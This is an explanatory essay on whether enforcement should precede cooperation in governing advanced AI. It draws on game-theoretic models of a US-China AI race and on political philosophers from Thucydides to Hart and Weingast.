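# Should security and enforcement come before cooperation in governing transformative technologies?

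## What does it mean to put security first, and what is the alternative?

Governing a dangerous technology means getting the people who could gain from it to accept limits on it. Students of politics have long disagreed about what makes such limits hold, and they now disagree about it for advanced artificial intelligence too. Suppose the governments of the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI development, both believe that rushing to build a very capable system, with fewer precautions, raises the risk of a disaster that would hit them both. Each would then be safer if neither rushed. But neither can be sure what the other's laboratories are doing, and a country that holds back alone may end up at the mercy of one that did not. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled this situation for the American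 research organisation RAND and found that two such countries can get stuck, because neither can change course alone without losing out, even though both would gain by changing together.

People who take the security-first view want the two governments to build enforceable control over the technology before they rely on anyone's goodwill. Enforcement means using penalties, exclusion, physical control or force to punish breaches of a rule or make them impossible. Institutionalists think that rules, repeated dealings and shared norms can restrain powerful states even though no authority stands above them. (Scholars of international relations call the absence of such an authority "anarchy", by which they do not mean chaos.) A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, and others criticise or punish those who breach it. An institution is a lasting set of rules with bodies or procedures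 that apply them, such as a court, a treaty or an inspectorate. Both camps also want verification, which means finding out whether a party keeps a rule. Verification differs from enforcement because a party caught cheating may still face no consequences.

### Why AI counts as a transformative technology

A transformative technology is one that could change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons did. The argument for including AI is that, while most inventions speed up one kind of work, an AI system that could do research would speed up the development of other inventions, including better AI. Each improvement could then speed up the next.

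In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of this loop may already be visible, because coding agents (AI programs that write and run software) now play a crucial role in building AI. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans, to have effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2023 survey they cite, more than half of 2,778 AI experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

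The American government's conduct in 2026 provides another kind of evidence. On 2 June an executive order set up a review of powerful AI models by security agencies before their release. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls, which states mostly keep for goods with a military use, on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, traces the executive order to Mythos's ability to find weaknesses in software.

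None of this settles how fast or how large the change will be. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' reply that even a brilliant idea has to pass through procurement, production and daily practice before it alters an economy. The Internet Governance Project goes further, treating AI as one part of a global digital market in which there is no real national race. A transformative technology also need not give anyone a decisive advantage, which is a lead so large that its holder no longer needs the consent of rivals or fears their retaliation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as steam power and factories did, rivals could keep pace and nobody would gain a decisive military lead. To gain one, the first developer of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) would need a sudden leap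 in military capability that undermined other states' nuclear deterrents. Many arguments for racing depend on assuming such a leap, which is a much stronger assumption than that AI will matter a great deal.

### Three claims that travel together

"Power comes first" can mean at least three things. As a description, it means that rules survive only where de facto power backs them. De facto power is the ability to get one's way in practice, whatever the law says, through force, money, numbers or control of something others need. As advice, the phrase means building enforcement before relying on agreement. As a moral claim, it means that power makes its holder right. People often slide from the description to the advice, and critics of the advice often attack it as though it were the moral claim.

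Accepting this description of states does not commit anyone to the advice to put security first. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and value their own survival above everything else, yet they conclude that the United States and China should agree not to build superintelligence, and that checks well short of perfect would be enough to keep the agreement going.

Someone can also support putting security first without believing that cooperation generally depends on enforcement. Firms mostly pay their invoices and strangers mostly queue without supervision, but a person who recognizes this could still want enforcement first for a technology where even a single breach might be unacceptable.

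Many people who want strong enforcement reject the moral claim. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that AI regulation serves human rights only if the regulator can enforce its rules, has leading AI development within its jurisdiction, and is committed to rights in a way that constrains both the state and the market. Without that commitment, he argues, the result is "enforced repression". His example is China, where he finds that the rules are enforced but there are few rights the ruling party cannot override. Even the American advocates of winning the AI race, as Katzke and Futerman describe them, defend an American victory by pointing to constitutional checks and a plural society, rather than by arguing that the winner would deserve to rule because it won.

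Finally, someone could hold only the moral claim, that the strong are entitled to rule. Such a person may accept that many rules work without power behind them, and would see no need for an inspectorate, since they think whatever the strongest party does is already right. History and experiments can help test the description and the advice, but a record of who prevailed cannot show that they ought to have prevailed.

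### Agreement and enforcement are separate questions

Whether a party accepted a rule that binds it is separate from whether it faces consequences for breaking that rule, so force and cooperation are not opposite ends of a single line.

| | Breach is costly | Breach costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The bound party agreed** | Inspected treaty: rivals accept a limit, let inspectors check it, and face a penalty or the end of the deal if they cheat | Voluntary pledge: the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023 |
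| **Someone else imposed it** | Export control or sabotage: the American controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Mere exhortation: the 2023 open letter that urged AI developers to pause for six months |

An inspected treaty is both fully cooperative and fully enforced, so it cannot be placed on a single line running from cooperation to enforcement. Its enforcement may be modest. Between two great powers, the penalty for cheating is often just that the other side stops complying too, which is enough if both sides value the deal.

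The export controls took effect at once, without an agreement behind them. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the ban on 30 June. In this case, a government was using its own laws to restrict a company. Nobody has that kind of legal authority over the United States or China, so a state that wants to limit a rival has to use pressure, such as denying it compute (the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems).

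Some cases fall between the cells. The executive order of 2 June asked companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release, but stated that it did not create a compulsory licence. Critics cited by the Internet Governance Project called the scheme voluntary in name only, because the government could retaliate against a firm that refused. If they are right, the scheme is closer to the export controls than to the pledges.

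People who put security first object to what is in the table's right-hand column. They can support a treaty with inspections, and so can institutionalists, who usually add that such treaties begin as pledges. The two sides disagree about what to do while no such treaty exists, and in particular about whether coercing a rival in the meantime makes a treaty more likely or prevents one.

### Two models of the same race

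Much of that quarrel is about which of two simple games the race resembles. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The second is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either can desert the other to chase a hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that a small change turns the first game into the second: joint cooperation must give a player a higher payoff than cheating a cooperative partner. With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, swapping the 5 and the 3 is enough.

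| One side | The other side | Payoff to the first side: prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the first side: assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes | Holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Rushes | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing earns 5 points instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that rushes. So both sides rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each side will later have both the motive and the power to break its promise. This is called a commitment problem. A penalty of more than 2 points for rushing would solve it, because holding back would then be the better move whatever the other side does. This is the security-first argument in its simplest form, though two sides that expect to meet again can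 sometimes impose the penalty themselves.

In the assurance game, nobody gains by cheating a partner who holds back. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both rush, and players end up in the worse one because they fear being the only one to hold back. How much confidence they need in each other depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs above, holding back is the better bet once a side thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a harsher example, with 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare whatever the partner does and 0 for a hunter left alone with the stag, so the chance must exceed three in four. Katzke and Futerman give joint restraint a value of 10, a joint race 1, racing alone 2 and abstaining alone 0, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. Their claim that imperfect verification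 would be enough depends on a similarly large gap between the two stable outcomes. The claim is reasonable if a race really is that dangerous, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the structure of the game and did not measure them.

Despite their study's title, Abraham and colleagues say the race could be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Let *A* be the value of AGI to the country that gets it first and *B* its value to the other. Let *x*, which is below one half, be the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one, and let *c* be the harm to each country if either is hasty. Against a careful rival, haste brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but also the harm *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and an assurance game if it is smaller. With made-up values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.3 for *x*, the dividing line is a harm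 of 16. In both games, haste is the best reply to a hasty rival, because a country suffers *c* whether or not it joins in. Even a government that is very frightened of the technology can therefore choose to race if it expects its rival to.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, bases the test on the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to turn the race into an assurance game, which makes a treaty feasible in principle. This is correct, but a treaty becomes easy only well above that threshold. At exactly 10 per cent, holding back makes sense for a state only if it is certain that its rival will do the same. On the post's other assumptions, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe lowers the confidence required to about 44 per cent.

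*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models rivals that may be unequal in capability, and assumes that a state which races runs a 15 per cent risk of losing control of what it builds. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest where capability nearly settles the result, the model predicts a race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9 times, the rivals face an assurance game, in which each would pause if it expected the other to do the same. Above that, each would pause even if the other did not. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of expert opinion, the paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The thresholds are therefore better read as an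 illustration of how the answer changes with the stakes than as estimates.

Unequal rivals can also face a situation that fits neither game, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion." The leader is frightened enough to pause and likely enough to win that it can take the risk, but the laggard sees the pause as its only chance to overtake. Reassuring the laggard that the leader won't cheat doesn't help, because that fear isn't its motive. The leader would have to change the laggard's incentives, by buying it off or threatening it.

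## Why would rights and norms need power behind them?

The case for putting security first starts from the claim that anyone who follows a burdensome rule does so because breaking it would leave them worse off. If nobody can punish violations, the rule lasts until someone powerful would gain by breaking it. Most of the steps in this argument came from a Greek historian, two seventeenth-century philosophers and a nineteenth-century lawyer. Modern scholars of international relations extended it to states, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson applied a version of it to AI in 2026. Some of the steps are much stronger than others.

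### Appeals to fairness between unequals

In 416 BC Athens, the leading naval power in Greece, sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos. The small island was a Spartan colony that had tried to stay neutral between Athens and Sparta. The Melians refused to become tribute-paying allies, so the Athenians besieged them. Thucydides records in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the Athenians then killed the men they captured and sold the women and children as slaves.

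Thucydides presents the talks before the siege of Melos as a dialogue, probably in his own wording. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, saying that questions of right arise only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ...". They would not accept Melian neutrality because they thought their subjects would see it as proof of Athenian weakness. The Melians responded by appealing to Athens' own interests. They called the freedom to appeal to fairness when in danger a "common protection" that Athens would want if it ever fell, and they warned that attacking one neutral would make enemies of the rest. They also counted on Sparta to rescue them, but it did not.

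Eleven years later the Athenians lost their fleet. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that nobody in Athens slept that night, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, and Sparta could have done it. The Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave a Greek city that had served Greece so well in the wars against Persia. At Melos the Athenians had dismissed their own record against Persia as fine talk that nobody would believe.

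Leniency also served Sparta's interests, because the peace terms left Athens with twelve ships and a duty to follow Sparta in war. Even so, Sparta did less than it could have, so the Athenian claim is too sweeping as a general rule. It is still true that neither the Melians nor the Athenians could make their conqueror listen to an appeal to fairness, and Athens was lucky that Sparta chose to spare it.

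### A promise exposes whoever keeps it first

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes starts from almost the opposite picture of power. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people are close enough to equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. Nobody is safe, so even people who would be content with what they have gain a reason to strike first. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, just as a spell of bad weather includes the hours between showers.

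Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Suppose two people with no power above them agree that one will deliver goods now and the other will pay later. The one who delivers has no assurance of payment and, in Hobbes's words, "does but betray himself to his enemy". Hobbes's remedy is a power above both that punishes a breach by more than the breaker would gain.

Hobbes thought it rational for people to seek peace and to give up as much liberty as others will, though they need not go first. In his view, anyone who cheats despite good assurance that others will comply is choosing war. His account sounds more like the assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma.

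Hobbes also weakens his own claim in a passage about a "Fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever that pays. He replies that nobody survives a state of war without allies, and that allies will not knowingly keep a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. So a prudent person keeps his word if the other side has already done its part, even with no sovereign to punish him. The threat of exclusion enforces the promise if others learn about the breach and the cheat still needs them.

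The argument of Hobbes's Fool is strongest when breaking an agreement would gain the cheat so much that he could afterwards ignore "the power of other men", which is very nearly a decisive advantage. Hobbes answers that such attempts will probably fail, and that a success teaches others to try the same thing. Both answers depend on the odds, so they would be weaker against a technology that offered the cheat a good chance of a lasting victory.

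Enforcement also requires some cooperation to come first. Hobbes's sovereign is strong because many people have agreed to lend it their strength. Hobbes allows that a ruler may instead take power by conquest, but a conqueror needs an army that obeys him.

### A promise lasts as long as it pays

Hobbes thought that a man who promises money to a robber must pay it unless the civil law releases him. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza disagreed. In *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), he argues that the victim may pretend to accept the robber's terms and then break them, because a promise binds only while keeping it is useful. He adds that it is foolish to expect anyone to keep a promise forever unless breaking it would do him more harm than good. Alliances between states, he says, likewise last only as long as the danger or advantage that produced them.

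This is hard to fault as a forecast about bare promises between rivals. But it supports enforcement less than it seems to, because Spinoza counts the hope of a greater good, as well as the fear of a greater evil, as a reason to keep a promise. A firm that delivers on time because it wants the next order fits his account, even though no one has threatened it. He requires an incentive to keep the promise, and the prospect of future profit can be one.

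This view of promises rests on Spinoza's claim that anyone's natural right extends exactly as far as his power. Big fish eat small ones, he says, by "sovereign natural right". In the chapter *Of Natural Right* of his later *Political Treatise*, he concludes that a person alone among enemies has a right that exists "in opinion rather than fact", because he cannot enforce it, and that people who join forces have more right than they had separately. Power therefore comes largely from cooperation. Spinoza also observes that a captor who chains or disarms a man controls only his body. Fear and gratitude can control his mind as well, but only while the feeling lasts.

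### Law as a command with a threat attached

The English legal theorist John Austin made force part of the definition of law. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined*, a set of lectures he published in 1832, he describes law in the strict sense as law "set by political superiors to political inferiors". It consists of commands, and a command is an expressed wish backed by a threat of harm to anyone who ignores it. The American export controls on Anthropic's models easily fit this definition, but a treaty between the United States and China would not, since neither is the other's superior. Austin classed international law with social etiquette as "positive morality".

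This definition settles what to call such rules but not whether people follow them, and people do follow a good deal of etiquette. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later objected that the definition also does not easily cover rules that bind the lawmaker.

### States with nobody above them

Hobbes compared rulers to gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. He thought this standoff less miserable than a war among individuals, because armed rulers still protect their own subjects' work, and he did not conclude that the world needed a single sovereign.

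The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the comparison into a theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argues that states under anarchy live by self-help, meaning that each has to see to its own safety and so puts security ahead of economic gain. The structure of the international system pushes them into this, and only a change in that structure would release them. Waltz (2000) later remarked, without recommending it, that the sure way to abolish war would be to abolish international politics. He saw benefits in anarchy, since states keep their autonomy and avoid the expense of running a hierarchy. In his theory, they also restrain one another by arming and forming alliances, without a superior to enforce it.

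In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) assumes that no authority stands above states, that they can use force, that none can be certain another won't attack it, that they want to survive and that they act rationally. He infers that they will fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals. He argues against the hope that institutions can change this behaviour, and mainly criticises institutionalists for neglecting relative gains. A state offered 10 from an agreement that gives its partner 20 would sign if it cared only about its own gain. It might refuse, and give up the 10, if it feared its partner would turn the extra 10 into weapons.

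This matters more when a gain is easier to turn into military strength. Extra income from tourism may never become military strength, while progress in AI research might do so quickly, and in that respect Mearsheimer's argument is stronger for AI than for most trade. But it applies less to agreed limits than to joint projects, because a leader that accepts a freeze keeps its lead. The side that is behind is more likely to object, since a freeze makes its inferiority permanent, as in the "subversion" case that Roussel and colleagues modelled.

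Critics have also challenged Mearsheimer's five assumptions. In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that three of them (uncertainty about others' intentions, the primacy of survival, and rationality) are either untenable or too weak to support the conclusions. Slenzok's main objection is to the idea that states treat national survival as an absolute goal. Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would spend resources on institutions that do not matter. Katzke and Futerman accept most of Mearsheimer's picture but not his pessimism.

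### Security before democracy

None of these writers shows that enforcement has to be built first. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni did argue about what should come first, though for countries rather than technologies. In *Security First*, Etzioni (2007) opposed the American policy of exporting democracy and wanted the United States to put basic security first, meaning freedom from deadly violence, maiming and torture. He thought democracy might follow, but would inevitably fail without security. According to the magazine Reason's summary, he argued that democracy grows from within by stages, and that outsiders who try to impose it turn people against them. An article in The National Interest, also titled *Security First*, makes the same argument and gives Weimar Germany and Russia since 1990 as examples.

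Two failures don't show that failure is inevitable, and a country may lack both security and a stable democracy for the same underlying reasons. The argument also applies poorly to relations between great powers. Etzioni was thinking of places where a local or foreign government could provide security, but no one can provide it to the United States and China. Even the article's example of Libya was partly a bargain. Pressure helped persuade Libya to accept responsibility for bombing Pan Am flight 103 and agree to pay compensation, and the United Nations lifted its sanctions in return in 2003.

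### Promises that a change in power will break

The strongest argument that states need enforcement holds even if they neither crave power nor misread each other. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, points out that because war is costly, under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Anarchy alone does not explain why they fail to reach it. Fearon found essentially two explanations consistent with rational leaders. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. The other is the commitment problem.

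In a simple example, states A and B divide a pie of 100 in each of three periods. If they fight in the first period, A wins with probability 0.6. B is stronger from the second period on, so A's probability of winning falls to 0.2. War brings each side a one-time loss of 10, and the winner takes every remaining pie.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period, over 300 | 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 | 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 |
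| War in the second period, over 200 | 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 | 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 |
| Deal: A takes 100, then 40, then 40 | 180 | 120 |

The deal in the last row leaves each side 10 better off than an immediate war, but A has to consider what B will do in the second period. B can then expect 150 from fighting over the two remaining pies, so it will let A have at most 50 of the 200. A may get even less, since it will by then be weak enough to settle for 30. The most B can credibly offer at the start is therefore 150, the whole first pie plus 50 later. Fighting now is worth 170 to A, so A fights. B may be sincere when it promises more, but its motives will have changed by the time the promise falls due.

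This war requires a large shift in power as well as anarchy. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, A could still secure 90 from the last two pies by threatening to fight. With the first pie, A would have 190, which is better than war, so the two states could keep the peace without an authority above them. The deal in the table would also hold if B lost more than 50 by breaking it, because B would gain 50 by cutting A's later share from 80 to 30. And if each side lost more than 80 by going to war, instead of 10, B could keep the peace by giving A the first pie alone.

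Fearon described several kinds of commitment problem. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism behind them, including in preventive wars, which states start to keep a rival from overtaking them.

A fast-moving technology could create the kind of shift the example needs. Armies and industries usually take years to grow, which gives rivals time to respond. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might widen before a rival could catch up. The leader could also copy a new system across its existing data centres much faster than it could build a fleet. The rival might see this coming but not know how close it was, because the evidence would be inside laboratories. Fearon's problem of private information would then make the commitment problem worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence,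 concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it.

That conclusion holds only if the shift is large, fast and foreseen. If AI spreads gradually, the situation is closer to a fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Nuclear weapons also make war far more destructive, so a pre-emptive attack on a nuclear power makes sense only if the attacker fears something about as bad as nuclear war.

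The example also suggests that an agreement might work if B promises not to take the steps that would make it strong, while A can still punish a breach. B cannot credibly promise to be generous once it is strong. If the odds stay at 0.6 and 0.4, splitting each pie 60–40 gives A 180 and B 120, and in every period both do better by keeping to the split than by fighting. They need no outside enforcer as long as A can detect B's preparations early enough to act. For AI, this favours limits on development over promises about how the winner will behave.

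### Some enforcement, or a single enforcer

Fearon's logic supports the claim that a limit needs some loss attached to breaking it, at least where power is about to shift. That loss need not come from a single superior. Trading partners or allies could impose the loss of 50 that would hold B to its deal, or B could forfeit a deposit. Hobbes's answer to the Fool relies on the other members of an alliance, and Waltz's states balance against each other.

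Hobbes wanted a single power because, he says, allies disagree about how to use their joint strength and fall out once they no longer have a common enemy. He also wanted people to submit to an arbitrator because they judge badly in their own disputes. These are real weaknesses in enforcement by equals. If Washington accused Beijing of a secret training run and Beijing denied it, other countries would have to decide whom to believe before they could punish anyone. But a body that only decides what happened, and leaves punishment to others, does not need an army. A single enforcer is also dangerous because nobody can enforce anything against it. The Melians, for example, had no one to appeal to against Athens in 416 BC, when Athens controlled the sea.

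### Why the strong are not right because they are strong

If thieves rob a traveller on an unpoliced road, the lack of police helps to explain the robbery but does not excuse it. People can have a right even when it is not secure, and the case for enforcement is mostly about making rights secure.

Hobbes ties justice to power more closely than most people would, since he holds that nothing is unjust until a common power exists. On this view a conqueror in the state of nature does nothing unjust, but it doesn't follow that he deserved to win. Hobbes insists that everyone acknowledge others as equals by nature, and he complains that reasoning like the Fool's has allowed "successful wickedness" to pass for virtue.

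Spinoza comes closest to saying that power makes right. Yet he gives the same natural right to fools, madmen and fish, so having it is no sign of merit. On his account, a ruler has the right to command only while he can enforce his commands, so a successful rebel gains as much right as the ruler he removed once had. People therefore can't use this principle to decide which side to support while the outcome is still open. Spinoza turned to reason for that, and he thought nobody could doubt that people live much better by its laws. Austin separated a law's validity from its merit more plainly, holding that a law is valid because of who made it, even if it is a bad law.

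## How can rules restrain those who hold the power?

Institutionalists can accept much of what Hobbes and Spinoza wrote about promises and still think rules bind powerful people. They point out that power nearly always depends on other people's cooperation, and that rules affect whether those people give it. This could work in several ways, each depending on conditions that may not hold. Realists such as Waltz and Mearsheimer, who explain world politics mainly by power and security, have a reply to each.

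### Rulers need people to obey them

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, found it surprising that a few people so easily govern the many. The governed always have more force on their side, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". Opinion here means people's beliefs that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule and that property is rightly held. Even a Roman emperor who could drive his unarmed subjects like animals had to lead his guards by their opinion.

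Hume argues that a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone. One man's bodily strength doesn't reach far, so people fear a tyrant only because they believe that others will carry out his orders. Hume therefore counts fear and the hope of reward as secondary supports. He also says that a ruler's power may rest on "the presumed opinion of others". If so, people who all detest a ruler may go on obeying him because each expects the rest to obey.

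Realists can find their answer in the same essay, where Hume says a government is very secure if it has the support of "those who have the force in their hands". A ruler whose soldiers are content can ignore most other people. How much his need for support restrains him depends on how many people he needs and whether they would refuse him. A government that relies on taxes and conscripts has to consider more opinions than one that sells oil and hires foreign troops. The people it needs may also want the wrong things, as when guards who enjoy plunder keep an emperor from stopping it.

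### Officials who treat the law as a reason

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart begins his objection to Austin with a gunman who orders a bank clerk to hand over money. The clerk is obliged to hand it over, in the sense that he will suffer if he refuses, but nobody would say he has a duty to. Hart thought Austin's sovereign was too much like this gunman. Austin had left out what Hart called the "internal point of view", the attitude of people who treat a rule as a standard for their own conduct and as grounds for criticising others. A judge with this attitude may refuse to apply a decree that the legislature never passed, simply because she doesn't regard it as law.

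*The Nature of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains Hart's view that every legal system depends on higher-order rules about what counts as law, how to change it and how to settle disputes. On this view, these rules are law only because officials accept them as worth following. The rules therefore restrain a ruler somewhat, since his orders have little effect unless judges, clerks and police recognize them as valid. Threats alone cannot explain why these officials follow the rules. If police obey because they fear their commanders, and commanders because they fear a minister, someone near the top must be obeying for another reason.

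An official's reason for accepting the rules might be a salary. Realists can add that a ruler may bribe, frighten or replace officials who take the law too seriously, and that their successors may sincerely believe his word is law. Hart allowed that a legal system could survive with only its officials accepting the rules while everyone else obeyed out of fear. His mechanism therefore protects people only if officials accept rules that limit the ruler and the ruler can't easily do without those officials.

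In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, a review of research on legal order, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) object that many accounts assume either that a government already exists to punish offenders or that people are disposed to obey the law. The first assumption doesn't help a country without such a government, and the second leaves the disposition unexplained. They want to show how people could sustain law without such a government or disposition.

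### Knowing when to resist together

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can defeat either group alone, but a violation of rights fails if both resist. A group that resists gives something up whether or not the resistance succeeds.

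Cason and Mui (2012) assign point values to the model in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. A group that is robbed loses 6 points, but the ruler gains only 3 because the seizure destroys the rest. If he robs only one group, he can give 1 of his 3 points to the other to gain its support. The table below also assumes, purely for illustration, that each group starts with 8 points and loses 1 if it resists.

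| What happens | Group A has | Group B has | Ruler gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler respects both groups' rights | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Ruler robs both, and neither resists | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ruler robs both, and both resist | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Ruler robs A and pays B, and neither resists | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Ruler robs A and pays B, and only A resists | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Ruler robs A and pays B, and both resist | 7 | 7 | 0 |

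If the ruler robs both groups, they face an assurance game. Each is better off resisting if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will join in. They may still submit, because neither can be sure the other sees this as the moment to act.

Robbing only one group is safer for the ruler. Group B has 9 points if it stands aside and 7 if it helps A resist successfully, so in a single encounter it stands aside. Group A expects this and gives in, since resisting alone would leave it with 1 point instead of 2. The ruler can therefore violate A's rights even though the two groups together are strong enough to stop him.

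If the groups expect to deal with the ruler repeatedly, B has a reason to help. It gives up 2 points now, but it would lose 6 each time the ruler robbed it while A looked on. The two groups also need to agree on what counts as a violation, because a tax that A calls robbery may look to B like ordinary policy. A constitution or a pact between their leaders can settle this in advance. If it bars the ruler from raising taxes without parliament's consent and he openly does it anyway, each group knows that he has broken the rule and that the other knows it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. A ruler who expects both groups to resist has his own reason to respect the limit, which Weingast describes as self-enforcing.

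Hadfield and Weingast extend the idea to law in general. In their account, ordinary people punish offenders by refusing to cooperate with them or by damaging their reputations, and a legal institution defines which acts deserve punishment. The model works only if the rules have qualities such as clarity, openness and stability, because people cannot learn from a vague or secret rule when to act.

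The laboratory evidence on repetition is less encouraging. Cason and Mui found that when the same people played repeatedly, leaders still robbed one player and paid off another at least half the time. Repetition also let leaders punish favoured players who had resisted by robbing them next, and they often did. When the experimenters reshuffled the players' labels each round, so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, favoured players resisted significantly more.

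Communication helped more. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui (2015) found that joint resistance succeeded 58 per cent of the time when players could write freely to each other, compared with 15 per cent when communication was more restricted. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) replaced each decision-maker with a group and found the same rates of resistance and robbery, which makes it a little easier to apply the results to parties or governments. But laboratory participants don't risk prison for organising, and real rulers can censor messages.

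### Legal power and actual power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish de jure power, which the law gives someone through means such as a vote, an office or a veto, from de facto power. A crowd that fills the capital may have great de facto power for a few weeks without having any votes. The elite could promise the crowd lower taxes or land, but would have little reason to keep the promise once it dispersed. Fearon found the same commitment problem between states. Extending the vote makes the concession more credible because it gives the people in the crowd a say after they disperse.

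An elite that loses legal power can make up for it with de facto power by spending more on lobbying, bribery or armed supporters. Legal rights help the weaker side only if other people will act on them. Weingast's model suggests how that happens, since scattered groups can use a known limit to judge when to combine the strength they already have.

Hume thought legal standing could matter even to the rich. He argued that a wealthy class with no constitutional share of power might remain without one for several ages, because the public would not support its taking one. But if the constitution gave the class even a small share, the class could gradually enlarge that share. He thought the House of Commons had done this in England.

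The English revolution of 1688 is a test of how far force explains legal limits on rulers. On a common account, partly associated with Acemoglu and Robinson, merchants' growing wealth shifted the military balance towards Parliament, which then used its strength to impose the rule of law on the Crown. The economists Greif and Rubin answer that Parliament had no army during the revolution and could not credibly threaten to create one. They also found no evidence that merchants' voluntary contributions had shifted the military balance. If they are right, Parliament did not bind the Crown by being better armed. Force still mattered, since William of Orange landed with a Dutch army before James II fled.

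The wider record is a reason for caution about relying on constitutions. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 would fail within sixteen years. They argue that such a constitution survives only if everyone with the power to overthrow it has an incentive not to. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, lists a condition that realists would readily accept: no party to a dispute has a big advantage in a civil war. A constitution can therefore do a lot to keep roughly matched groups from fighting, but it can do much less to restrain a group that expects to win easily.

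### When both sides expect to meet again

The groups in Weingast's model can combine against a ruler, but two great powers may have no third party to help restrain either of them, so each has to rely on what the other will do in future. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a side gets *T* = 5 points for rushing while its rival holds back, *R* = 3 if both hold back and *P* = 1 if both rush. Suppose the two powers play this game repeatedly, and each holds back until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round.

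Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a side gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the side is impatient or thinks that there may be no next round. Holding back throughout is worth

*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *w*).

Cheating now earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth

*T* + *wP* / (1 − *w*).

Holding back is at least as good as cheating if *R* / (1 − *w*) ≥ *T* + *wP* / (1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) and rearranging gives

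*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At that weight, holding back and cheating are both worth 6 points. Two selfish rivals can therefore keep an agreement without any authority above them if each gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one.

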